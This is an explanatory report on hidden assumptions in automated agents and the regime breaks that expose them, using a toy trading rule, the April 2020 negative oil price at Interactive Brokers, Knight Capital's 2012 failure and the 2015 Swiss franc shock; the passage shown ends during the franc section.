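# Hidden World-Model Assumptions in Automated Agents and How Regime Breaks Expose Them

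## World models, hidden assumptions and regime breaks

An automated agent observes its environment and acts on it without a person approving each action. The term covers programs that sell a customer's holdings when the deposit behind them runs low, software that splits a large share order into many small ones, and language models that read messages, call other programs and spend money. Some engineers reserve the word "autonomous" for more capable systems. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) defines autonomy by independent decision-making, limited human intervention and operation in unpredictable environments, and classes simpler systems as automated. The distinction matters little here because a ten-line script and a language model can fail for the same reason. Each works only while certain things about the world stay true, and nobody may have written those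 things down.

Suppose a toy program trades a commodity future, a contract to buy a commodity at a set price on a later date. After each day's close, it computes the average of the last 20 closing prices. If that day's price is below 95% of the average and the program holds nothing, it buys one contract. It sells once the price is back at or above the average. With an average of $100, it buys below $95 to sell near $100. Its designers tested the rule on ten years of prices, found that nearly every such dip recovered within weeks, and let the program run.

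### Explicit and implied world models

The buying and selling rule is the program's policy. A policy maps an agent's observations and goal to its next action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of action a at time t given the history h of observations and past actions and the task g. Zhu separately writes the environment's behavior as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, e), the probability of the next state given the current state, the action and the environment e. In the narrow sense, a world model approximates this second distribution.

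Researchers use the term more loosely than this. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that it often means a video generator in computer vision and a text-based simulation in work on language agents, though they too treat predicting the next state as its core. This report uses the term broadly, to mean whatever a system represents or implies about how its environment behaves, including what follows from the system's own actions.

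The word "implies" matters because the toy program contains no forecast. It only compares two numbers and sends an order. But buying at $95 makes sense only if prices tend to rise after a dip by more than the trading fees, and if the order itself does not move the price. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that every system that interacts with the world needs a model of it. They say that simple controllers contain this model only indirectly, because engineers use differential equations at design time and put only the resulting control laws into the machine. A different trading program might simulate a thousand price paths each evening and choose the order with the best average result. Its world model is explicit, so a reviewer can inspect it and compare its forecasts with the market. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes the same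 distinction for learned systems, between an internal simulator and knowledge held in the network's representations.

Specialists disagree about whether language models are model-free. Bloomfield and Rushby called them model-free in 2024, but allowed that implicit models might emerge from the statistics of the training text. Zhu gives more weight to that possibility, since the text is full of actions and their consequences. Whoever is right, any policy that works under some conditions and fails under others relies on some assumption about the world.

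### Assumptions, stated and hidden

An assumption is a condition on the environment that must hold for the system to work as intended. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the idea exact. They separate the real system w and its environment e from the designers' model m and the data x used to build and test it. An assumption A is a statement about all four together, a combination they label u, and its role is to carry a result from the desk to the world:

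(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model and data satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee G. For the toy program, Ĝ is "the rule made money on ten years of recorded prices" and G is "the rule makes money in the market". If A is false, the historical test is still calculated correctly, but it no longer shows that the rule makes money in the market. The program may still make money there by luck.

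An assumption is hidden when a system depends on it but the specification does not state it and no code checks it at runtime. In *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, Harel, Aßmann and colleagues give the example of the year-2000 bug, where two-digit dates relied on the assumption that every year begins with "19". Another example is the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when software components that had to work together used different units of measurement.

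Such assumptions differ in what they are about, and the toy program has at least one of each of four kinds.

Some hidden assumptions concern which values are possible. The program sets its buying threshold at 0.95 times the average price, which is below the average only when the average is positive. Futures prices can fall below zero, as one US oil contract did in April 2020. If the average is −$10.00, the threshold is −$9.50, which is above the average. At a steady price of −$9.80, the program would buy one day because the price is below the threshold, sell the next because it is above the average, and then buy again, paying a fee each time.

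Other assumptions concern how past data bear on the future. The program depends on dips continuing to recover as they did in the ten years covered by the test. Li and colleagues give the general form of this assumption as "no distribution shift", meaning that the data in operation follow the same distribution as the data used in design.

The rule also depends on other traders being willing to sell near $95 and buy near $100. If a hundred firms run the same rule, their programs will all try to sell at the average at the same time, and the price may collapse before most of the orders go through.

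The last kind of assumption is about the agent's own inputs and situation, for example that the price feed is current, that it is in dollars and not cents, and that the program's record of what it holds is right. If the feed freezes at $94, the program buys regardless of the true price. Language-model agents make similar assumptions. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that find the right note or document but, without reading it, write code for the format they expect it to have.

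Designers probably leave out these conditions on inputs more often than any others. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance for physical systems such as cars and robots. Assumptions about models made up 53.8% of the labels they assigned, and assumptions about sensing and perception only 8.5%, even though the safety of these systems depends on their sensors. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers assume good sensing without saying so. These papers came from fields that specialize in guarantees, so designers of ordinary software are unlikely to state their assumptions more fully.

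These kinds of assumptions overlap in practice. If other traders stop buying dips, an assumption about their behavior fails, and so does a relation fitted to past prices.

### Unknown, known and checked

What an assumption is about is one matter, and who or what keeps track of it is another. Three states are easy to confuse.

A system may depend on an assumption that nobody knows about. If no designer ever imagined that an average could be negative, no document mentions the possibility and no reviewer asks about it. The Patriot missile defense system may be an example. In 1991 it missed an incoming missile because small timing errors had built up. Harel and colleagues trace the failure, in retrospect, to an assumption that operators would restart the system frequently.

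In other cases, people know the assumption but the system does not check it. Every trader might be able to explain that the toy rule depends on dips recovering, while no code measures whether they still do. Harel and colleagues further distinguish cases where everyone concerned would give the right answer if asked from cases where the condition is recorded only in code or documents that the people who need it never see.

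Alternatively, the system may check the assumption as it runs. For example, adding the line "do not trade if the average is zero or less" makes the system check its assumption that prices are positive. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) makes such checks a design goal. It recommends that engineers look for assumptions that are sufficient for the system to meet its specification and that the system can monitor efficiently as it runs.

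Finding an unknown assumption requires some method, but once an assumption is known, someone only has to write a check for it. Without that check, the program will keep trading after the assumption fails, even if the assumption is in the specification and therefore not strictly hidden.

*When Errors Become Narratives*, a 2026 study, examines silent failures in one language-model agent system in production use. It identifies five classes of failure, one of which is mismatched design assumptions. Across the five classes, incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest-lived ones occurred at the boundaries between components, where no test ran.

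According to Harel and colleagues, almost every line of code carries some assumption, so checking them all is not feasible. Many are harmless and save money. For example, a business program that stops with an error message relies on someone to read it, and usually someone does. It is hard to tell in advance which assumptions are worth checking.

### Regimes and regime breaks

A regime is a period in which the environment's rules and statistical relations stay roughly the same. A regime break is a change of regime that makes previously learned or coded relations false.

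Suppose the dips in the toy market recovered because a government stockpile agency bought the commodity whenever it became cheap, and the agency now stops. The price drops to $94 and the program buys. The price then falls to $80 and to $60, where it steadies. The 20-day average eventually falls to meet it, which satisfies the selling condition, and the program sells at a loss of $34. The code has not changed, but the break has exposed an assumption that was there from the first day.

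*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change: frequent small drifts in relations, rare large jumps in relations, and an economy's repeated returns to a few familiar states. Each needs different statistical tools. A method built for slow drift, for example, will spread a sudden jump over many periods.

Even in a clear downturn, it can be unclear whether the regime has changed. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, describes two ways to interpret a recession. It could be a run of unusually bad shocks in an economy that works as before, or the economy could have switched to different dynamics. In his simplest model of the second interpretation, growth has one average in expansions and another in recessions, with fixed probabilities of moving between the two. By the official US recession dates, a quarter of expansion is followed by another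 95% of the time. After the first bad month, the toy program's designers would have little data to tell whether they were seeing a bad shock or a regime change.

Much of the theory and testing of agents leaves out regime breaks. Zhu's framework holds the environment fixed within an episode and its dynamics constant over time. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of language-model agents also assume a stable environment. In its own tests, on a grid puzzle whose rules could change partway through, some agents failed to adjust after the change. Engineers can sometimes keep a physical machine's environment stable, which they cannot do for a trading program. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a maintenance robot for solar farms that works inside a fence, which helps keep the robot's assumptions true.

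The classic account of why fitted relations break is the economist Robert Lucas's critique of 1976. Economists then fitted equations to past data and used them to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the coefficients in those equations summarize how people behaved under the old policy. People make choices based on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their choices and therefore the coefficients. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical relation between inflation and unemployment. When a government tries to lower unemployment by raising inflation, people come to expect the inflation, and the old trade-off weakens. A fitted relation can therefore shift when policy does, but the size of the shift has to be measured case by case. In the toy market, private traders may have bought dips only because the agency was backing them. If so, they leave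 when the agency does, and a model fitted to their earlier purchases is wrong from that day.

### Why a good record does not reveal an assumption

Suppose the toy program has run for 1,000 trading days, about four years, without a regime break, alongside a second version that refuses to trade at negative prices. If prices stayed positive throughout, the two programs' records are identical, and studying them cannot show that only the first program has a flaw.

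A record of 1,000 trading days without a break, roughly four years, puts only a loose limit on how frequent breaks can be. If p is the chance of a break on any one day, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 days is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. That value is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. Statisticians approximate it with the Rule of Three, which puts the bound at about 3/n after n trials without an event. The record is therefore compatible with a daily chance of 0.3%, at which the chance of at least one break in the next 250 trading days, roughly a year, is 1 − 0.997²⁵⁰, or about 53%.

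Compatible is not the same as likely. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against feeding the upper bound into further predictions as though it were an estimate. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior, a distribution over possible values of p chosen before seeing the data. The same 1,000 days then give quite different answers:

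| Method | Daily chance of a break | Chance of a break in the next 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian, Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | 0.05% | 11% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% | 20% |
| 95% upper bound | 0.3% | 53% |

Both priors are standard ways of expressing ignorance, yet their results differ by a factor of nearly two. Winkler and colleagues note that such priors put half their weight on values of p above 50%, which is rarely believable, and recommend using real knowledge of the case. For a market, that means knowledge of the stockpile agency and its budget, which the trading record doesn't contain. Bringing the 53% down to 5% by the same method would take about 14,600 more clean days, or 58 years.

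O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes that the Rule of Three itself assumes independent events with a constant probability. Regimes tend to violate both conditions. If the agency is running out of money, for example, the chance of a break rises every day even while the record still shows no breaks.

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, drops the independence assumption and lets the world switch between a calm and a crisis regime. The rise in a model's error after training then equals the change in the share of crisis days multiplied by the difference between the model's error in a crisis and in calm. For example, if a model trained only on calm days errs on 40% of calm days and 90% of crisis days, a year with one crisis day in five raises its error rate by 0.2 × 0.5, from 40% to 50%. Poudel also constructs two environments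 that produce identical calm data but have different futures, so no learning method can use that data to distinguish them, however much of it there is.

Poudel tested the penalty he derives from this reasoning on 25 years of stock index prices. It tracked the rise in error well (a rank correlation of 0.73), but only when he supplied the actual share of crisis days in the later period. When he estimated the penalty from the training data alone, it did not correlate significantly with the rise in error, as the timing of the next crisis could not be predicted from past data, even though the data included examples of what a crisis looks like.

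## Assumptions fixed in code: oil below zero and Knight Capital

The oil contract that fell below zero in April 2020 was a future on West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the benchmark US crude. It trades on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), part of CME Group, and each contract covers 1,000 barrels. Anyone who still holds one when trading ends must take delivery of the oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, so traders who can't store it sell before then. Trading in the contract for May delivery ended on April 21.

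The price collapsed the day before. *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gives a timeline. The session opened on the evening of Sunday, April 19, at $17.73 a barrel. On Monday the price fell below zero at about 2:08 p.m. Eastern time, which meant sellers were paying buyers to take the contracts. Twenty minutes later it stood at −$39.55. The settlement price, which the exchange calculates from trades between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m., was −$37.63.

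### What the broker's software did

Interactive Brokers, a large US online broker, does not let customers hold this contract close to delivery, so none of them held it. Some held two related contracts instead, the E-mini crude oil future on NYMEX and a WTI future on ICE Futures Europe, a rival exchange. Both pay out in cash according to the NYMEX price, so both settled at −$37.63. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), which the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes how the firm's systems failed one after another.

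The trouble began in Ticker Farm, the system that passed market prices to customers' screens and to the firm's other programs. It rejected negative prices for the two contracts as errors. This filter is sensible for most of what a broker trades, since a share price of −$5 is almost certainly a mistake. But after 2:08 p.m. it was rejecting correct prices, so customers could not see how far the market had fallen.

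Customers also could not close their positions. The system rejected limit orders, which set the worst price a customer will accept, if that price was negative. Once the market was below zero, it also rejected orders to sell existing holdings. Some customers had entered market orders, which accept whatever price is available, while the price was still positive, but the system did not send these on if the price went negative before they left the firm. Some buy orders did go through at negative prices, even though the system was blocking sales.

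The credit system, which calculates what each account is worth, received no negative prices, so it overvalued every long position (a bet on a higher price). For example, if the last price it received was one cent, it would have been overvaluing each 1,000-barrel long contract by about $37,640 at settlement.

That error disabled the last safeguard. Interactive Brokers generally sells a customer's positions automatically when the account no longer covers its margin, the deposit required against losses. This liquidation program is an automated agent in the sense used here, and it was in the same position as the toy program with a frozen price feed. It did nothing because the accounts appeared to have enough margin. It is less clear whether it could have saved much money, since it would have been selling into a market that fell almost $40 in 20 minutes.

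The firm estimated its customers' losses at more than $82.57 million. It compensated 272 of them, an average of about $304,000 each. The compensation covered only losses from the price falling below zero, and only for customers who had been logged in at some point while prices were negative. A customer who had bought at $10 a barrel still lost that $10. The CFTC (2021) announced a settlement that September, ordering a $1.75 million penalty and restitution of the same $82.57 million, which the firm had already paid.

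### The flaw in the margin formula

While reviewing the day's trades, Interactive Brokers found a separate fault. Before a customer opens a position, the credit system checks that the account holds enough initial margin. For the ICE contract, the system required the lesser of two amounts, the value of the contract or the firm's own "house" margin, which was $8,462.50 that day:

required margin = min(1,000 × price per barrel, $8,462.50)

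The 1,000-barrel figure is the NYMEX contract size. In *Mish International Monetary Inc. v. Vega Capital London, Ltd*, a lawsuit over the price fall, federal judge Shah (2025) describes the ICE contract as the same one but settled in cash.

At the previous Friday's close of $18.27, the contract was worth $18,270, so the formula correctly gave the house margin. Below about $8.46 a barrel, the contract was worth less than the house margin, so the formula used the contract's value instead and the required deposit fell with the price. The customer in the table has $84,625, exactly enough for ten contracts at the house margin.

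| Price per barrel | Margin the system required | Contracts the customer could open |
|---|---|---|
| $18.27 | $8,462.50 | 10 |
| $5.00 | $5,000 | 16 |
| $2.50 | $2,500 | 33 |
| $1.00 | $1,000 | 84 |

At $2.50 the ratio is 8,462.50 / 2,500, or about 3.4 (the table rounds down to whole contracts). This fits the CFTC's finding that customers could open more than three times as many contracts as they should have been able to. A contract bought at $2.50 and held to settlement lost $40.13 a barrel, or $40,130. Ten contracts lost $401,300, and 33 lost about $1.32 million. The proper margin would have covered only about a fifth of the loss, so a correct formula would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

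The CFTC does not explain why the cap existed. It makes sense if prices cannot fall below zero, because someone who buys at $2.50 a barrel can then lose at most $2,500 per contract, so no larger deposit is needed. On that reading, the margin formula and the price filter relied on the same assumption, but they failed at different times. The formula was already setting deposits too low while the price was still positive, so an alarm for negative prices would have come too late for anyone who had bought at $2.50.

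### What the broker knew

CME had warned its members repeatedly. On April 3 it marked certain energy contracts as able to trade below zero, and on April 8 it published a plan for negative prices. On April 15, CME Clearing's *Testing Opportunities in CME's "New Release" Environment for Negative Prices and Strikes* (2020) invited firms to try such prices on their own systems. Interactive Brokers knew about the assumption in its price feed and had written and begun testing some of the necessary changes, but had not put them into use by April 20. By April 22 it had fixed enough for customers to see and trade at negative prices.

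The firm discovered the margin flaw, which the CFTC calls "latent", only from the trades that the flaw had let through. CME's notices mentioned negative prices, but they could not list every line of a broker's code that depended on prices staying at or above zero. The test environment would not have helped much, since it covered NYMEX crude futures and options on them, and the flaw affected the ICE contract. A tester who put −$37.63 into the formula by hand would have seen the flaw at once, because the required deposit comes out at −$37,630, but someone would have had to suspect the formula first.

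### The same assumption in a pricing model

The assumption of positive prices is also built into the standard formula for valuing options on futures. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, called the strike. Exchanges need to value options every day, including ones that hardly trade, in order to set margins. The usual model, Black-76, is a version of the Black–Scholes model. The older Bachelier model comes from a doctoral thesis of 1900. Choi, Kwak and colleagues (2021), in *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model*, set out the two assumptions about how a futures price F moves:

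Black-76: dF = σF dW

Bachelier: dF = σ_N dW

Here dF is the change in price over a very short time, dW is a random shock from a normal distribution with mean zero, and σ and σ_N measure volatility. The only difference is the F on the right-hand side of Black-76, which makes each move proportional to the current price. A shock that moves a $20 contract by $1 moves a $2 contract by 10 cents and a two-cent contract by a tenth of a cent. The price can approach zero, but its steps shrink as it does so, and it never arrives. After time T the price is

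F_T = F₀ exp(σW_T − σ²T/2)

where F₀ is today's price and W_T is the sum of the shocks. An exponential is always positive. The logarithm of the price has a normal distribution, so the price itself is called lognormal. In the Bachelier model, the shocks simply add up to F_T = F₀ + σ_N W_T. Nothing stops this sum from being negative.

The value C of a call option with strike K, before discounting for interest, follows from each assumption:

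Black-76: C = F₀N(d₁) − KN(d₂), where d₁ and d₂ = ln(F₀/K) / (σ√T) ± σ√T/2

Bachelier: C = (F₀ − K)N(d) + σ_N√T n(d), where d = (F₀ − K) / (σ_N√T)

N is the cumulative normal distribution and n is its density. Black-76 takes the logarithm of the futures price divided by the strike. With a futures price of −$37.63 and a strike of $10, that ratio is −3.763, which has no real logarithm, so a program using the formula returns an error or nonsense. The Bachelier formula uses the difference between the two prices, which can be calculated even when one is negative.

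With Friday's price of $18.27 and a volatility of 200% a year, which is very high, the standard deviation of the price after a month is about $10.55 under the Bachelier model, and the chance that the price is below zero is about 4%. Under Black-76 that chance is zero at any volatility. But the Bachelier model still assumes that shocks are normally distributed and of steady size, and it would not have predicted April 20 either. At the same volatility, the standard deviation for one trading day is about $2.30, and the price fell by $55.90, or 24 standard deviations, from Friday's close to Monday's settlement.

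Choi and colleagues also describe a family of models between Bachelier, which has no price floor, and Black–Scholes, which has a floor at zero. The floor in these models is −(1 − β)A/β, where A is a reference price and β runs from 0 (Bachelier) to 1 (Black–Scholes). With A at $18.27 and β at one third, the lowest possible price is −$36.54. The settlement price of −$37.63 was below that floor, so it would have been impossible under that model as well.

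The same issue had come up before 2020. According to Choi and colleagues, people had long considered it a defect of Bachelier's model that it allowed negative prices, until interest rates fell below zero in some countries after the 2008 financial crisis and bond traders had to reconsider.

### CME's published trigger

CME stated the assumption in its own models and set a price at which it would drop it. CME Clearing (2020), the part of the group that guarantees trades and collects margin, published the plan on April 8. If WTI futures for any month settled between $8 and $11 a barrel, CME Clearing might switch its options models to Bachelier. If any month settled below $8, it would switch on the following trade date, with a day's notice. It already used Bachelier for options on price differences, which are often negative.

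This was much better than what the broker had. The people responsible knew their model's limits, had tested a replacement and had announced when they would use it. But the early warning also relied on an assumption, that prices would fall gradually enough for a daily settlement to land between $8 and $11. The May contract settled at $18.27 on Friday and −$37.63 on Monday, skipping that range, so the early warning never came. The rule for prices below $8 still applied.

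CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020), issued on April 21, announced that the change would take effect with the margin run at the end of trading on April 22, two days after the settlement that triggered it. Futures trading did not have to wait for the change, since CME's systems already handled negative futures prices. ICE also switched its oil options to Bachelier.

The change lasted about four months. CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020), dated August 13, announced that every affected product would return to its earlier model from August 31. (Whaley, like Black 76, excludes negative prices.) The Bachelier model has drawbacks too. *The additive Bachelier model with an application to the oil option market* (2025) notes that its basic form leaves out the "smile", the way the volatility implied by option prices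 varies with the strike. Few models both allow negative prices and fit option prices at every strike and maturity.

### The dispute over why the price fell

According to the CFTC's staff report, the pandemic had cut demand for oil, storage at Cushing was filling up, and traders still held 108,593 May contracts at the start of April 20, far more than usual so close to expiry. The staff state in a footnote that they do not identify the root cause of any price movement.

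Dan Berkovitz, one of the agency's own commissioners, called the report "incomplete and inadequate" the same day in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* (2020). His best argument is that demand and storage were no better on April 21, the day after the negative settlement, yet the May contract settled at $10.01, so those factors alone cannot explain −$37.63. He added that Cushing held about 60 million barrels, with a working capacity of 76 million, and that it had held more than 60 million for long periods between 2015 and 2017 without disrupting the contract. He also faulted the staff for not analyzing the last 20 minutes of trading or the effect of "trade at settlement" orders, which let two traders agree during the day to trade at whatever the settlement price turns out to be. People have used these orders for manipulation before.

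The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, defended the report in a press release (CFTC, 2020), saying that the agency could not provide a more definitive analysis at that time and could neither confirm nor deny reports of investigations. Scott Mixon, a senior CFTC economist, told S&P Global that staff wanted to keep "debatable conclusions" apart from solid facts (Weber, 2020). That is a fair reason for caution, but the report left anyone who had to guard against a repeat without an explanation.

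Storage may have been scarcer than Berkovitz's figures suggest. The US Energy Information Administration's *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020) points out that other firms may already have leased some of the empty space. *The Negative Pricing of the May 2020 WTI Contract* (Fernandez-Perez, Fuertes and Miffre, 2023) traces much of the shortage to traders who had bought the May contract, sold later ones and booked tanks to hold the oil in between. It links the crash to the many other holders of the May contract who had not booked tanks and had to sell. It also finds that funds tracking oil indexes, which some experts had blamed, did not cause the crash.

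The most recent account turns forced selling into a pricing model. Zimbidis and Sircar (2026), in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze*, divide traders into those who can take delivery and those who cannot, and write the observed price as

F_obs = (1 − ε)F_lic + εH

F_lic is the price if everyone could take delivery, H is the distorted price at which holders who cannot take delivery can get out, and ε is those holders' net position as a share of all open contracts. If H is negative enough, the observed price is negative even though F_lic is positive and lognormal. About 88% of the open contracts closed during April 20, which fits this explanation. The Bank of China, which had bought futures to cover an oil-linked product for small investors, was among the forced sellers. But total figures do not show how many holders were unable to take delivery, so Zimbidis and Sircar can calculate the imbalance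 that would have produced the price but cannot confirm that it existed.

Manipulation remains a rival or additional explanation. In the lawsuit before Judge Shah, a coin and metals dealer alleges that a group of traders at Vega Capital London arranged to buy at the settlement price and sold all day to push that price down, making $632.8 million. The defendants reply that they gave sellers a buyer, and that prices might have fallen further without them. Shah's June 2025 ruling dealt with whether the case suited a class action and did not decide who was right.

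The cause of the negative price matters to anyone designing a warning, because storage bookings are visible weeks ahead and a plan to manipulate the close is not. The broker's software would have rejected a price of −$37.63 whatever the cause. Zimbidis and Sircar's model suggests why it had seemed so safe to assume that prices would stay above zero. Oil that someone can store is nearly always worth something, but the software was handling contracts, which can carry an obligation that costs more than the oil is worth.

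### Knight Capital and the reused flag

Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012 came from a change in the meaning of one message inside its own systems, and did not depend on unusual prices. The firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traces the failure back nine years.

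Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which received "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's platform and split each one into smaller "child" orders. SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg. A counter tracked how many shares of the parent order had traded and stopped Power Peg when the order was full. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would no longer have stopped when an order was full, but nothing started it for seven years.

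In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to begin on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. "Yes" had once meant "run Power Peg" and would now mean "run the new code". Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

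When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the same flag, started Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced 4 million trades. These left Knight with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, on which it lost more than $460 million.

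Knight could safely leave Power Peg in place if nothing ever called it, move the counter if no running code needed it in its old position, and reuse the flag if every server interpreted it the same way. The last condition is an assumption about a program's own inputs, the kind designers seem to write down least often. Seven years of normal operation could not have revealed the missing counter, because Power Peg never ran in that time.

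Knight got a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

The attempted repair made the problem worse. While looking for the fault, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Rolling back a bad software release is common, but it assumes that incoming messages still mean what they meant to the previous version. The orders still carried the reused flag, so without the new code, those servers started running Power Peg too.

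Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected that limit to the programs that sent orders, so the limit could not stop them. Its main monitoring screen did not display account limits, so anyone watching it had to remember them. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

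Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend drill. Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding a line about test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons.

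## Assumptions fitted to past data: the Swiss franc and language-model traders

Anyone at Interactive Brokers could have read the line of code that rejected negative prices. Many agents also depend on numbers calculated from past data, such as how far a price usually moves in a day, and these assumptions are harder to see. Such a number describes the regime its data came from but doesn't identify that regime, and the agent keeps using it after the regime has ended.

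The Swiss franc is an unusually clear example because one public announcement began the regime and another ended it. On September 6, 2011, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) said it would no longer let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, because an expensive franc threatened the Swiss economy. It promised to buy unlimited foreign currency to hold that floor. At 9:30 a.m. London time on January 15, 2015, it dropped the policy without warning. The European Central Bank's daily reference rate for the euro fell from 1.201 francs to 1.028.

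### Volatility and value at risk

Historical volatility is the standard deviation of past returns. If pₜ is the price on day t, the daily return yₜ and the volatility σ over n days are

yₜ = ln(pₜ / pₜ₋₁)

σ = √[ Σ(yₜ − ȳ)² / (n − 1) ]

where ȳ is the average return. Value at risk (VaR) turns this into an amount of money. The one-day 1% VaR is the loss that a position should exceed on only one day in a hundred:

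P(loss > VaR) = 1%

If returns follow a normal distribution with an average near zero, the VaR of a position worth V is 2.326 × σ × V.

Someone has to choose which days count. One common method gives the last 500 or 1,000 days equal weight. Another, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), gives recent days more weight by updating the estimate daily:

σₜ² = 0.94 σₜ₋₁² + 0.06 yₜ₋₁²

If the price does not move, the last term is zero and σ shrinks by about 3% a day. This happened just before the break, when the reference rate stayed at 1.201 for five trading days in a row.

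In *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (2015), the economist Jon Danielsson applied six standard methods to the franc, all of a kind that regulators approve or even require. His companion page on Models and Risk (2015) gives each method's VaR forecast for January 15 on a position of €1,000. Dividing a forecast by 2,326 gives its implied daily volatility. The actual return that day was −15.55%.

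| Method | Daily volatility | 1% VaR on €1,000 | Size of the move in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 1,000 days | 0.49% | €11.42 | 32 |
| Equal weights, 500 days | 0.21% | €4.91 | 74 |
| EWMA | 0.07% | €1.59 | 227 |

The actual loss on €1,000 held against the franc was about €144. Losses should exceed a 1% VaR forecast two or three times a year, so a single failure proves little, but this loss was about 90 times the EWMA forecast. Even the highest forecast from the six methods, taken directly from the worst 1% of past days, was only €14.04.

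### What 227 standard deviations measures

The number of standard deviations does not measure how rare the event was, because it varies sevenfold across methods for the same move on the same day. The results differ because each method weights past days differently. The 1,000-day window reaches back to early 2011 and includes that summer's turmoil, while the 500-day window falls entirely within the period of the floor. EWMA gives most of its weight to the last few weeks before the break, when the rate hardly moved.

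Taken literally, the 1,000-day figure implies that such a move happens once in about 10²¹⁷ years. Danielsson also tried extreme value theory, which fits a separate curve to the largest past moves, and got a more believable estimate of once a century. But that estimate also depends on the window, and with 500 days of data it becomes once in almost 4,900 years.

None of these methods includes the event that mattered, the SNB changing its mind. Suppose q is the chance that the floor goes on a given day. Then

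P(large fall) = (1 − q) × P(large fall | floor stays) + q × P(large fall | floor goes)

Prices recorded under the floor give a good estimate of the first probability on the right, which is close to zero, but very little information about q. If q was one in a thousand and a large fall was certain once the floor ended, the chance of a large fall was one in a thousand, however small σ had become. The 227 standard deviations therefore measure how wrong the model was, since the SNB had been suppressing the movement that the model was meant to measure.

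It is unclear whether anyone could have estimated q. Some traders called the move a 300-standard-deviation event, according to FX Markets' *SNB's Danthine calls franc losers narrow-minded*. The SNB's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, replied that it was "absolutely certain" the floor would end. He was right that it could not last forever, but this was little help in setting a margin requirement for the following week. Three days before the break, a member of the SNB's board had said that the floor "must remain the cornerstone of our monetary policy". *Judgment Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites three attempts to infer the chance of a break from option prices. Two found it low and one found it close to 50%.

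Everyone in the market knew about the floor, but the volatility models had no variable for it. A program that relied on those models could not check the assumption that the floor would hold.

### Stop-loss orders and margin at FXCM

Brokers that lend to currency traders usually rely on being able to sell in time. A stop-loss order closes a position once the price reaches a level the customer has chosen. Automatic liquidation programs, like the one at Interactive Brokers, close positions to protect the broker. The retail broker FXCM had one that revalued each account in real time, as its chief executive explained in Euromoney's *FXCM CEO reveals next steps post-SNB disaster*.

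Both safeguards assume that prices move without gaps. A customer who buys N euros at price E and sets a stop at S plans to lose at most N × (E − S). The actual loss is N × (E − X), where X is the price the euros sell for. X is close to S only if buyers are still there when the price reaches S.

Breedon and colleagues reconstructed the morning from the records of EBS, the main electronic platform for trading the franc. Before the announcement, buyers had orders in place for more than €450 million, most of them presumably from the SNB. These orders disappeared at 9:29:45, 15 seconds before the news. The price held for 44 seconds after the announcement and then fell through 1.20. A few times during 9:31, nobody on the platform was offering to buy euros at any price for several seconds. Human traders supplied about half of the liquidity over the first 23 minutes. Programs that banks ran largely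 for clients accounted for more than 79% of the franc's rise in that time. This category includes automatic liquidation, but the data do not show how much of the selling came from it.

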